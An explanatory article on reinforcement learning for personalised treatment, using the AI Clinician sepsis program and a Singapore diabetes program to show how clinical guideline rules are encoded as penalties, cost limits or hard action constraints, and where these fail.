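# Reinforcement learning constrained by clinical guidelines: how safety rules are enforced in personalised treatment, and where they fail

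## How reinforcement learning chooses a treatment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the outcomes of past decisions which decision to make next. It suits problems that require a series of decisions and where the result is known only later. Much of medicine fits this description. A doctor sets a dose, watches the patient, changes the dose, and may find out only weeks later whether the treatment worked. Researchers have trained such programs on patient records to recommend treatments for conditions including sepsis, HIV, epilepsy and diabetes.

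A reinforcement learning program maximises whatever outcome its designers chose to score and takes no other aspect of good care into account. Researchers therefore add rules from clinical guidelines, the written recommendations that medical societies publish on how to treat a condition. The several methods for adding them differ considerably in how strictly they enforce the rules. Following one program from patient record to recommendation helps show where a rule can act.

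### The AI Clinician

The usual example, now a historical one, comes from *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018), which describes a program built from the records of about 17,000 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. Critics soon objected to its methods. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the program was a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses to patients directly.

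Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure due to infection. Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, report roughly 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. Blood pressure often falls dangerously because the blood vessels widen and hold too little fluid. Intravenous fluids refill the vessels, and vasopressors (drugs such as norepinephrine) tighten them. Both treatments raise blood pressure, but too much of either can do harm. Excess fluid, for example, can collect in the lungs. Clinicians disagree about the balance between the two, so the records contain many different treatments for similar patients, which made the problem attractive for reinforcement learning.

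The designers divided each patient's stay into four-hour windows, covering up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. For each window they collected 48 variables, including age, vital signs, laboratory results and the treatment so far. A clustering algorithm sorted the windows into 750 groups of similar windows. Each group is one *state*, the program's representation of a patient at one decision point.

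An *action* is one treatment option at a decision point. Here it is a pair, one band of fluid and one band of vasopressor:

| Band | Fluid over four hours (mL) | Highest vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 2 | 1–50 | up to 0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

Combining five fluid bands with five vasopressor bands gives 25 actions. The *reward*, the number that scores an outcome, is +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care, −100 if not, and zero at every intermediate step.

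A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. It assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the patient got there. In a hospital this is a simplification, because a patient who is improving and one who is getting worse can have the same readings at a given moment. Unless the measurements include enough history, both patients are assigned the same state and get the same recommendation.

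The program learns a *policy*, a function that takes the patient's state and returns an action. Training searches for the policy with the largest total reward, in which later rewards count slightly less than earlier ones. The *discount factor*, γ, sets how much less. The AI Clinician used 0.99 per window, so a death late in the stay counts nearly as much as an early one. Survival at the end of 20 windows, for example, is worth 100 × 0.99²⁰, or about 82, at the start.

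The program's designers chose the four-hour window as a compromise because the data were patchy, and they conceded that it was coarse. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), who replicated the program in *Trajectory Inspection*, pointed out that a vasopressor acts within half an hour. A drop in blood pressure, the dose that followed and the recovery can therefore be averaged together in a single window. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured the effect in a simulator with 30 virtual diabetes patients. Every program they trained on four-hour windows did worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions it had learned from.

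### Q-values and the Bellman update

The program ranks the 25 treatments in a state by their *Q-values*. A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the estimated total future reward of giving treatment a in state s now and following the policy afterwards. On the AI Clinician's scale, ignoring the discount, a Q-value of 60 corresponds to an 80% chance of survival, since 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. In each state, the policy chooses the treatment with the highest Q-value.

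The hard part is that the reward comes only at the end, while the program needs a score for every window before it. The solution is to define each Q-value through the Q-values of the next window, a relation called the Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \,\right]$$

Here r is the reward received in this step, s′ is the state that follows, and the maximum runs over the treatments a′ available there. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over the states that might follow. *Q-learning*, the method behind most later treatment programs, starts from arbitrary Q-values and corrects them with one recorded step at a time:

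$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

The learning rate α sets how far each record moves the estimate.

Suppose a patient with low blood pressure receives a little fluid and a low vasopressor dose, and the current Q-value of this treatment is 40. Four hours later the patient is still in intensive care, so r = 0, and the records show a new state where three treatments have Q-values of 60, 50 and 20. The highest is 60, so the target is 0 + 0.99 × 60 = 59.4. With α = 0.1, the new Q-value is 40 + 0.1 × (59.4 − 40) = 41.94. The Q-value rises by about two points because the treatment led to a state where a treatment with a higher Q-value is available. A patient's last window has no next state, so the target is +100 or −100. Over many passes through the records, these final scores come to affect the Q-values of treatments given in the first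 hours.

The AI Clinician solved the same equation slightly differently. Its designers counted how often each treatment in each state led to each next state and turned the counts into probabilities. They then recalculated the values until the best treatment in every state stopped changing. Most later programs replace the table of 750 states with a neural network that takes the measurements directly and returns a Q-value for each treatment.

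### Learning from records alone

In games and robotics, a reinforcement learning program improves by trying things out. Nobody can let it try doses on critically ill patients, so medical programs almost always use *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns only from stored records. The pattern of treatment that clinicians followed in those records is called the *behaviour policy*. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies published between 2016 and 2026. Three tested their program in a prospective trial with people, two used a simulator, and the other 45 used past records for both training and testing.

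The maximum in the Bellman equation is a particular weakness in offline learning because it can select a treatment whose value is overestimated. Suppose the second state in the worked example had a fourth treatment, which clinicians hardly ever gave there. Its true value is 30, but the few patients who received it happened to do well, so its estimate is 100. The maximum is now 100, which raises the target from 59.4 to 99, and the update moves the first Q-value to 45.9 instead of 41.94. The error about a rare treatment has inflated the score of a different treatment four hours earlier, and further updates will carry it further back. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same two steps, in which maximisation selects the most optimistic error and the update then spreads it.

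A program that can act on its own estimates can discover such a mistake by trying the overrated treatment and lowering its estimate when the results are worse than predicted. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) stresses that offline learning lacks this correction. Neural networks add to the problem because they produce an estimate even for treatments that no patient in the records received.

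Ji and colleagues found a clear case in their replication. In one state, where most readings were near normal, clinicians usually gave no vasopressor and about 30 mL of fluid, enough to keep the line open. The policy recommended a vasopressor and 848 mL of fluid. Clinicians had chosen that combination 6 times out of 632, and all six patients survived. Of the 161 patients who received the usual treatment, 148 survived and 13 died. The rare treatment therefore scored 100 on the reward scale and the usual one roughly 84, so the policy preferred the rare one. One of the patients in this state was recovering well from heart surgery, and her doctors were using diuretics to remove fluid.

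Six survivors out of six patients is very weak evidence that the rare treatment is better. All six would survive about 60% of the time if it were exactly as good as the usual treatment, and about a third of the time if it were twice as deadly. A policy that picks the highest of up to 25 such estimates in each of 750 states is bound to choose some treatments that look good only by chance. These will mainly be vasopressor doses, which have the least data. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* used the same 25-way division, and clinicians in its records avoided vasopressors about 85% of the time, even though 20 of the 25 actions include one.

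The AI Clinician's designers had anticipated some of this and excluded any treatment seen fewer than five times in a state. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues reported that clinicians had given the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, which leaves 237 where they had not. Ji and colleagues looked at the 100 states where the recommended treatment was rarest and found that it had been recorded an average of 6.4 times per state, barely above the cutoff. In 99 of these states, clinicians most often gave no vasopressor, but the policy recommended one in 87 of the 100. These 100 states accounted for about a quarter of all recorded steps.

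Before a policy is used to recommend treatment, researchers can judge it by *off-policy evaluation*, which uses old records to estimate how patients would have fared if the policy had chosen their treatment. Most such estimates rely mainly on patients whose clinicians happened to make the same decisions as the policy would have, and these patients can be few. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) cites a sepsis policy for which the records of 3,855 patients provided only as much statistical information as a few dozen would.

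### What a guideline recommends, and why a policy may depart from it

To write a clinical guideline, a panel of specialists reviews the evidence on a condition and votes on recommendations for treating it. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) contain 129 statements from a panel of 69 people. Each graded recommendation is either strong or weak ("conditional" in the 2026 edition).

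A strong recommendation, worded "we recommend", means that all or nearly all patients in the situation should get the treatment, or avoid it. The sepsis guideline strongly recommends an initial target of 65 mm Hg for mean arterial pressure (the average pressure over a heartbeat) rather than higher targets, and norepinephrine rather than dopamine as the first vasopressor. A weak recommendation, worded "we suggest", means that most patients should get the treatment, but a substantial minority might reasonably not, depending on their circumstances and wishes. The advice to give at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours is weak, as is the advice to give fluids first and add vasopressors if blood pressure stays low.

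Prescott and colleagues warn that weak recommendations are less suitable than strong ones for rigid enforcement, which matters to anyone turning a guideline into code. A recommendation's strength is also separate from the quality of its evidence. For example, the panel strongly recommends immediate antibiotics in septic shock, ideally within an hour, but rates the certainty of the evidence as very low.

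The AI Clinician's reward does not take any of these recommendations into account. A survivor scores +100 with or without the recommended 30 mL of fluid per kilogram. In the 79,000 admissions that the designers used for testing, patients received vasopressors 17% of the time. Under the policy, they would have received them 30% of the time, and less fluid on average. The program also could not represent some of the recommendations. Its designers converted all vasopressors into equivalent doses of norepinephrine, so it could not prefer one drug over another. The highest fluid band starts at 530 mL, so the program could not distinguish the 2,100 mL recommended for a 70 kg patient from a much smaller dose in the same band.

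Komorowski and colleagues left the guideline out of the reward partly on purpose. They argued that the right blood pressure target was still uncertain, and that trials had shown treatments improving short-term readings while worsening long-term survival. They wanted the program to find something better than current practice. Their point about rewards is fair, and Gottesman and colleagues similarly warn that a program rewarded only for reaching a blood pressure target may learn to overdose vasopressors. But these arguments do not justify letting the program ignore the guideline. Departing from a weak recommendation can be good medicine for a particular patient; however, a reward for survival does not distinguish a justified departure from one based on only six records.

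### Adding the rules

The alternative is to keep survival as the goal and state the rules separately. Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, set up treatment for diabetes in this way. With π for the policy, the constrained problem is:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} C_j(s_t, a_t)\right] \le c_j \ \text{ for every rule } j$$

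The first part is the total discounted reward from before. C_j scores violations of rule j at one decision point, for example 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and c_j is the most the designers will tolerate over a course of treatment. A limit of 0.1 allows one violation per ten patients on average, but it doesn't restrict which patients are affected, so all the violations could occur in those with kidney failure. For strict safety rules, c_j is zero.

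Designers can make a rule act at four points between the records and the patient:

- They can put it in the reward, by subtracting points whenever a treatment breaks the rule. Researchers later retrained the AI Clinician with a safety penalty of this kind.
- They can put it in the training objective. The reward stays as it is, and the algorithm maximises it under a separate limit on violations, as in the formula above.
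- They can apply it to the set of options. The program strikes out the forbidden treatments for a patient in a given state and ranks only what is left, the *feasible set*.
- They can check each recommendation before delivery. A separate program, the *runtime check*, tests it against the rules before a clinician sees it or a pump carries it out.

A penalty, or a limit on the average, is a *soft constraint*: it discourages violations but still allows them. Removing a treatment from the list is a *hard constraint*, because the treatment can't be chosen however high its Q-value. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, argues that firm clinical exclusions should never exist only as large negative rewards, since other rewards can outweigh them during optimisation. The six-patient treatment, for example, scored 100 against 84 for usual care, so it would still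 have ranked first after a 15-point penalty.

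## Turning a clinical guideline into rules a program can check

For a computer to evaluate the constraints in the problem above, each C_j must return a number for every patient and every treatment. Specialists, however, write guidelines in ordinary sentences for other doctors. Programmers have worked for decades on translating guidelines into rules a computer can check, and most of the difficulties arise in any decision-support software. In reinforcement learning, the rules must also be expressed in terms of the program's states and actions.

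### From a sentence to a rule

*MedGuideX* (2026) automates the procedure. A language model breaks each recommendation into the target population, the clinical condition, the action, any exceptions and the grade of evidence. The procedure drops recommendations that name no concrete action or cannot be written as "if this condition holds, do that". It then turns each remaining recommendation into a decision tree, and the tree into a short Python function that takes a patient's measurements and returns the guideline's advice.

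A treatment program needs two further decisions: which of its actions the rule covers, and how strictly the rule applies. For the advice against metformin in patients with failing kidneys, the whole translation runs as follows:

1. Pick the recommendation. Metformin is a common first drug for type 2 diabetes. The kidneys clear it from the body, so it can build up when they work very poorly, and doctors should not start it then.
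2. Name the measured variable. Here it is the *estimated glomerular filtration rate* (eGFR), which indicates how much fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Laboratories usually calculate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, together with age and sex. The unit is mL/min per 1.73 m² of body surface.
3. Set the threshold. The rule applies below 30. The programmer also has to decide what happens at exactly 30, where this rule does not apply.
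4. Map the rule to the program's actions. The diabetes program of Nambiar and colleagues has no action called "metformin". The matching one is "start a biguanide", after the drug class that metformin belongs to.
5. Decide whether the rule is hard or soft. Nambiar and colleagues made it hard, so the program removes this action whenever eGFR is below 30.

The strength of the recommendation is a reasonable starting point for the last step, but a strong recommendation can still have exceptions. A programmer who leaves them out makes the rule stricter than the panel's recommendation.

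### The four diabetes rules

Nambiar and colleagues used the records of 1.3 million clinic visits by 71,863 people with type 2 diabetes in Singapore. At each visit their program chooses one of 13 actions. Three of these change nothing but the doses of drugs the patient already takes: maintain, increase or decrease. The other ten each start a drug from a particular group, including three kinds of insulin. Four rules restrict the choice:

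| If the patient has | The program may not start | What the drug does | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| eGFR below 30 | a biguanide (metformin) | reduces the glucose that the liver releases | builds up when the kidneys cannot clear it |
| eGFR below 45 | an SGLT2 inhibitor | makes the kidneys pass glucose into the urine | lowers blood sugar less when the kidneys filter little |
| had pancreatitis (inflammation of the pancreas) | a GLP-1 receptor agonist | imitates a gut hormone that stimulates insulin release and reduces appetite | doctors worry about another attack |
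| an age above 70 | a sulphonylurea | makes the pancreas release insulin even when blood sugar is not high | can push blood sugar dangerously low, a greater risk in older people |

All four are *action constraints*: each forbids a certain treatment for patients in a certain condition. If A_j(s) stands for the actions that rule j leaves open in state s, the feasible set contains the actions that every rule leaves open:

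$$A_F(s) = A_1(s) \cap A_2(s) \cap A_3(s) \cap A_4(s)$$

For a 74-year-old with an eGFR of 38 who has never had pancreatitis, the program keeps metformin because the eGFR is above 30, but removes SGLT2 inhibitors because it is below 45. It also removes sulphonylureas because of the patient's age. The pancreatitis rule does not apply. Of the 13 actions, 11 remain, and the policy recommends the one with the highest Q-value.

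The rules cover only *starting* a drug. Suppose a patient has taken metformin for years and their eGFR falls to 25. The program can no longer start metformin, but it can still recommend maintaining or even increasing the current doses. The state includes the previous prescription, so a programmer could add a rule that removes both options. But the list of actions also limits which guideline advice a programmer can encode. None of the 13 actions stops a drug, so even with the added rule, the program couldn't recommend the obvious step of stopping metformin.

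In the Singapore records, clinicians followed each of the four rules in 98.1% to 100% of the visits where it applied. The lowest figure is for the rule on sulphonylureas in people over 70. Some of the prescriptions that broke this rule were probably mistakes, but a hard rule also blocks those that may have been sensible exceptions for fit patients with few alternatives.

### Rules about the patient's condition

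Much guideline advice sets a target without specifying the treatment, such as the sepsis guideline's blood pressure target of 65 mm Hg. This kind of rule is a *state constraint* because it concerns the condition the patient should be in.

den Hengst, Otten and colleagues (2024), in *Guideline-informed reinforcement learning for mechanical ventilation in critical care*, applied the distinction to breathing machines. They encoded the guideline by hand and sorted its content into the two kinds. A filter strictly enforces the action constraints. The state constraints became additional rewards for reaching a desirable condition. The difference in treatment has a simple cause: the program chooses the ventilator setting, so it can always avoid a forbidden one, but it doesn't choose how the patient's lungs respond.

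The diabetes program also has a state target for HbA1c, the share of haemoglobin with glucose attached. HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over roughly three months. Nambiar and colleagues put this target in the reward, which adds 1 point if HbA1c is at or below 7% at the next visit, subtracts 2 for an episode of dangerously low blood sugar, and subtracts 4 for a complication or death. These values determine how the program weighs benefits against harms. If one treatment has a 30-percentage-point higher chance of reaching the target than another, but a 10-point higher chance of a low-sugar episode, its expected reward is higher by 0.30 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.10, so the program selects it.

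Designers can convert a state constraint into an action constraint if they have a model that predicts the patient's next state. They then forbid every treatment that is too likely to lead to an unsafe one:

$$P(s_{t+1} \notin S_{\text{safe}} \mid s_t, a_t) \le \delta$$

Here S_safe is the set of acceptable conditions and δ is the largest risk the designers accept, say 5%. Unlike a check on eGFR, this rule depends on a prediction. It is only as reliable as that prediction, and predictions are least reliable for treatments that clinicians rarely gave.

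### Rules that need the patient's history

Clinicians raise and lower vasopressors gradually because a steep cut can make blood pressure collapse, and a steep rise can push it too high or disturb the heart's rhythm. Norepinephrine has a half-life of seconds to minutes, so the body responds to a new dose almost at once. Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, checked whether a learned policy followed this practice. They trained a neural network on sepsis records, gave it the same kind of 25-way choice as the AI Clinician, and tested it on 2,160 patients. The largest jump it could make in one step was between no vasopressor and the highest band, whose median dose was 0.786 micrograms per kg per minute. Clinicians had made such a jump in 57 patients (2.6%), while the policy recommended it for 756 (35%).

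A limit on dose changes has the form

$$|d_t - d_{t-1}| \le \Delta$$

where d_t is the dose now, d_{t−1} the dose in the previous window and Δ the largest change allowed. A policy cannot respect it without knowing the previous dose. Imagine two patients with identical readings, one on no vasopressor and the other on the highest dose. If the state leaves out the previous dose, both get the same recommendation. Giving both the highest dose is a dangerous jump for the first patient, and giving neither any vasopressor is a dangerous drop for the second. The remedy is to enlarge the state to (s_t, d_{t−1}). The limit then becomes an ordinary action constraint that a program can check at a single decision point.

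Jia and colleagues included the change from the previous dose in the state and penalised changes above 0.75 during training. The largest jump now occurred in 170 patients (7.87%), still three times as many as under the clinicians. The estimated reward fell from 10.9 to 8.07, compared with 7.16 for the clinicians. The new policy gave vasopressors 24% of the time instead of 38%, which probably explains part of the drop in jumps.

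The threshold of 0.75 also shows how much a small encoding choice can matter. The lowest non-zero band has a median of 0.04, and going from there to 0.786 is a change of 0.746. This is just below the threshold, so it is neither penalised nor counted as a jump in the results, although it is nearly as abrupt for the patient as a change just above the threshold. A threshold of 0.7 would have included it.

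The same applies to anything else a rule refers to. The pancreatitis rule needs a record of past illness, although a single yes or no is enough. The advice to give 30 mL of fluid per kilogram within three hours requires the patient's weight, the running total of fluid and the time since treatment began. A program that works in four-hour windows cannot check whether the fluid was given within three hours. One of the AI Clinician's 750 groups can contain patients on both sides of even a simple threshold, so the rule has to use the original measurements instead of the group number.

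### Vague wording and missing measurements

The sepsis guideline suggests adding vasopressors if blood pressure stays low after fluids. A doctor can interpret "stays low", but a programmer has to define it as a number of minutes below a certain pressure, and different people will choose different numbers. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Altammami, Ares-Rufo et al., 2026) reviews 47 studies on automating guideline work. One compared two encodings for high blood pressure, one produced by hand and the other through a structured document format. They contained 98 and 104 rules, and only 37% of the logic was identical. Another study on high blood pressure found that guidelines explicitly covered just 12.6% of theoretically possible patient profiles and 55% of patients. A program that blocks only what a rule prohibits would allow any treatment in cases the guidelines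 don't explicitly cover.

Missing data cause a similar problem. Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, translated British cancer guidelines into a logic language that treats any fact absent from the record as false. They point out that hospital records are often incomplete, so a missing entry doesn't mean the patient is free of the condition. This default is dangerous for a safety rule because the program would leave GLP-1 drugs available to a patient whose pancreatitis was never recorded.

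Gupta and colleagues want future systems to distinguish a condition that is absent from one that is unknown. Designers must then decide what the system should do when a condition is unknown. Withholding a treatment until someone checks is sensible for a diabetes drug that can wait a week, but it would be a bad default for antibiotics in septic shock, where the delay may do more harm than the treatment.

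Old values are harder to notice than missing ones. Nambiar and colleagues included a visit only if the patient had an HbA1c result from the past month and an eGFR from the past year. Suppose the 74-year-old's last eGFR, taken eleven months ago, was 47. Today it would be 38, but the program uses the old reading and keeps SGLT2 inhibitors on the list. A careful encoding gives each measurement an expiry date, after which its value counts as unknown. A year may be reasonable for someone with stable kidneys, but it would be far too long in intensive care, where kidneys can fail within days.

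Some facts that guideline rules depend on appear only in doctors' notes. *LLM-in-the-Loop execution of clinical quality language* (Eapen, Adaramewa and Li, 2026) describes modified software for Clinical Quality Language, a standard language for writing guideline rules. When a rule needs a fact from the notes, the software sends a language model a yes-or-no question about them. In a feasibility test, one model answered 72% of questions correctly and another 93%. If a program enforces a hard rule because of a wrong answer, it applies the rule to a patient it wasn't meant for.

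Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, measured how much bad inputs can worsen the output of good rules. Their software assigns lung cancer patients to one of nine guideline scenarios. With structured patient data, its choice matched the clinicians' treatment plan in 67.0% of cases. When they gave the same rules a free-text summary and a cancer stage guessed by a small language model, agreement dropped to 24.7%.

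### Rules written by language models

Encoding a guideline by hand can take months, so researchers increasingly have language models write the first draft. Gupta and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, to list the medical terms in the text, then the relations between them, and finally write the rules. The model turned a recommendation to consider an urgent CT scan into a rule with three conditions: the patient is at least 60, has lost weight, and has at least one of seven listed symptoms, such as back pain or new diabetes.

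That rule is correct, but many others were not. Three clinicians compared every rule with the original text, and for the lung cancer guideline they rated only about 55% as completely correct. Most errors were omissions, such as a missing "urgent". The model also had trouble with the order of events. For example, when the guideline advised doing a scan *before* draining the bile duct, the model failed to represent the drainage as a separate step. It rarely invented content. The researchers also ran the pancreatic cancer rules on 20 written patient cases. About 89% of the resulting recommendations were right, but the program produced only 77% of those it should have. Most of these errors came from the patient facts the model extracted. The cases triggered only about 64% of the rules, so the test could not reveal faults in the rest.

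Xie and Du (2026) got a better result under a stricter test in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*. An expert checked 565 rules that a language model had extracted from guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, and accepted the 80.1% whose conditions and action matched the text exactly. More than half of the errors came from lost context. For example, a recommendation in a chapter on type 2 diabetes may not repeat that the patient has type 2 diabetes, and without this condition the extracted rule applies to everyone. In a few cases the model confused "avoid" with "contraindicate", which could turn a soft rule into a hard one or the reverse.

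The highest figure comes from *Radiology Guideline-derived Decision Graph for Efficient Clinical Decision Support* (2026), where the source guidelines supported 266 of 276 extracted rules (96.4%). This figure does not account for recommendations that the software failed to extract. For safety, a missed prohibition is the worst kind of error, because nothing in the finished rule set shows that it is missing.

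Newer models will make fewer mistakes, but they can't recover a threshold that the guideline never gives. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Translating Multimodal Phenotype Documentations*, Yan, Xin and colleagues (2026) had two frontier models turn definitions of medical conditions into database queries. Both models captured the main logic from structured text but did much worse when they had only a diagram. Yan and colleagues concluded that the documentation limited the results more than the models did.

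For now, the most sensible approach is to have a language model draft the rules once, have people correct them, and then run them as fixed code. Lu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 write the code, then audited it, tested it on examples from the guidelines, reviewed it by hand and froze it before the evaluation. They also tried having a language model apply the guideline afresh to each patient. On identical inputs, the fixed rules matched the clinicians' plans in 79.9% of cases, compared with 59.5% for the best language model setup. They tested only small models for this second approach, so a frontier model might close much of the gap. Fixed code would still always give the same result for the same patient data, and a reviewer could trace which rule removed a treatment.

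There is little evidence yet from routine use. Altammami and colleagues reviewed 47 studies dating up to the end of 2025, and none tested such automation inside a working guideline program.

### Rules that conflict

Most guidelines cover one disease, but many patients have several. After correcting the extraction errors by hand, Xie and Du searched for contradictions among the rules from their 12 guidelines, which came from different Chinese medical societies. They used a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. When two rules gave opposite advice on the same drug, the solver checked whether one patient could meet the conditions of both.

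It found 37 pairs in which two rules gave opposite advice for exactly the same patients. For example, one rule continued SGLT2 inhibitors in patients on dialysis and another stopped them. In 115 pairs, one rule covered a subgroup of the patients covered by the other. Far more pairs, 2,442, had conditions that only partly overlapped. In one of these, one rule recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor for people with diabetes, chronic kidney disease and an eGFR of 30 to 45, while the other forbids the drug in people whose low blood pressure causes symptoms. Each rule is reasonable alone, but a patient with all of these conditions falls under both. These are counts of rule pairs, so they don't show how often conflicts affect real patients, and some of the combinations may be very rare.

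The 74-year-old with an eGFR of 38 is a more ordinary case. If this patient has chronic kidney disease, the rule just quoted recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, while the diabetes program forbids starting one when eGFR is below 45. A programmer combining the two sources would have to notice the conflict and then choose between them. Language models were poor at finding such conflicts. GPT-5, from 2025, found 19% of those in a test set, compared with 90% for Xie and Du's software. The comparison somewhat favours their software, because they built the test set from the software's output, which experts then corrected.

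Designers can resolve some conflicts by allowing rules of different strengths. Under one rule in the collection, metformin is contraindicated below an eGFR of 30, and under another it should be avoided below 45. A program can follow both by removing metformin as an option below 30 and penalising its use between 30 and 45. The conflict between kidney protection and low blood pressure can't be resolved this way. Someone with clinical authority has to decide which takes priority, and Xie and Du's software flags such cases for that decision.

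### When no treatment is left

Each added action constraint can only shrink the feasible set. The four diabetes rules remove at most four of the 13 actions, so at least nine always remain, including "maintain", "increase" and "decrease". Other rule sets may leave none. A rule that *requires* a treatment leaves only that treatment, and if another rule forbids it, no action remains.

Prohibitions alone can have the same effect. Suppose a sepsis patient on the highest of the five vasopressor dose bands develops a dangerous heart rhythm. One rule now forbids bands 4 and 5. Another limits changes to one band per window, which from band 5 forbids bands 1, 2 and 3. Each rule is sensible on its own, but together they forbid every dose, including zero.

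If the rules exclude every treatment, the program's choice may depend on how its code breaks ties. A common way to remove a treatment is to set its Q-value to minus infinity before looking for the highest. If all 25 values are minus infinity, they are tied, and the standard function in NumPy, a widely used Python library, returns the first entry. In the numbering that Jia and colleagues used, the first entry is no fluid and no vasopressor. The patient's vasopressor would stop abruptly, and no error message would appear.

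Designers therefore need to choose a fallback in advance:

- They can keep one default action that no rule may remove, such as "maintain" in the diabetes program. This suits a clinic where the patient returns in a few weeks. In septic shock, holding a failing dose for another four hours can be fatal.
- They can rank the rules and drop the least important until a treatment becomes available. In the example, the limit on dose changes would probably give way, and the program could move to band 3.
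- They can choose the treatment with the smallest total violation, after giving each rule a weight. This always produces an answer, but it turns hard constraints into soft ones for exactly the patients whose conditions are most complicated.
- They can have the program recommend nothing and alert a clinician. I­t is the most cautious option when a clinician is at the bedside, but an automatic pump still needs a dose to deliver in the meantime.

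Designers can also look for such patients before the program goes into use. A solver like the one Xie and Du used can search for a combination of measurements under which the rules forbid every action. If one exists, the solver returns it, and clinicians can decide what a patient with those measurements should receive.

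## Penalties and cost limits during training

A designer can leave every treatment on the list and change only how training scores it. The simplest way is to subtract a fixed number of points whenever a treatment breaks a rule:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, C(s,a)$$

C(s, a) is 1 if treatment a breaks the rule in state s and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the penalty. The rest of Q-learning stays the same, so adding a rule to an existing program takes little work, but choosing λ is harder.

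### When a penalty changes the choice

A penalty stops the policy from choosing a forbidden treatment only if it exceeds the gap between that treatment's Q-value and that of the best permitted one. If the two values are 62 and 40, a penalty of 20 leaves the forbidden treatment ranked first at 42, while a penalty of 30 lowers it to 32 and the policy switches to the permitted treatment. In another state the gap might be 35, and a penalty of 30 would not change the choice. Designers don't know these gaps beforehand because the Q-values are learned during training.

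A penalty also sets how much a treatment must improve the estimated chance of survival to justify breaking a rule. On the AI Clinician's scale, each percentage point of survival is worth 2 points, so a 30-point penalty lets the policy break the rule whenever this raises the estimated chance of survival by more than 15 percentage points. That exception might be defensible if the estimates were accurate, but they can be far off for rare treatments.

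### The four sepsis hazards

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, tried a fixed penalty on the AI Clinician itself. The team included several of the program's designers. They used a procedure from safety engineering in which developers list the ways a system could cause harm, turn each into a testable requirement, and feed the test results back into the design. Sepsis has no agreed definition of a wrong dose, so they relied on expert opinion and the literature to define four hazards. These cover too little and too much of both fluids and vasopressors:

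| Hazard | Patient's condition | Unsafe treatment | Decision points with this condition | Clinicians' unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low pressure | mean arterial pressure below 55 | no vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Too much vasopressor | mean arterial pressure above 95 | more than 0.65 micrograms per kg per minute | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
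| Fluid withheld | mean arterial pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5 | no fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Too much fluid | mean arterial pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | more than 240 mL of fluid per hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

Pressures are in mm Hg. Central venous pressure, measured in the large veins near the heart, roughly indicates how full the circulation is. Festor and colleagues call it a poor indicator, but the records contained no better one. They also found no clear cutoff for low or high blood pressure, so they repeated their first comparison of the clinicians and the program over a range of thresholds. The original program made fewer unsafe choices than the clinicians for three of the hazards. For withheld fluid, the difference was not statistically significant.

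They then retrained the program with Q-learning, subtracting 30 points for every recorded decision that matched a hazard. They arrived at 30 by trial and error, as the amount needed to change the policy. The results over all 984,269 decision points were:

| Who chose the treatment | Unsafe choices | Share of decision points |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original policy | 20,079 | 2.0% |
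| Retrained policy | 18,929 | 1.9% |

The clinicians' counts for each hazard add up to slightly more than 21,489, presumably because one decision can involve two hazards. The retrained policy made 12% fewer unsafe choices than the clinicians, but about half of this difference existed before the retraining. The penalty removed 1,150 unsafe choices, about 6% of those the original policy made.

### Why most unsafe choices remained

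Festor and colleagues don't explain why the effect was so small. The most likely reason, by inference, is that many gaps were larger than 30 points. Their analysis of the clinicians' decisions supports this, because it found that clinicians more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients with less organ failure and low lactate (a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen). These patients were probably more likely to survive anyway, and their survival would give "no treatment" a high Q-value even though the lack of treatment didn't cause them to survive.

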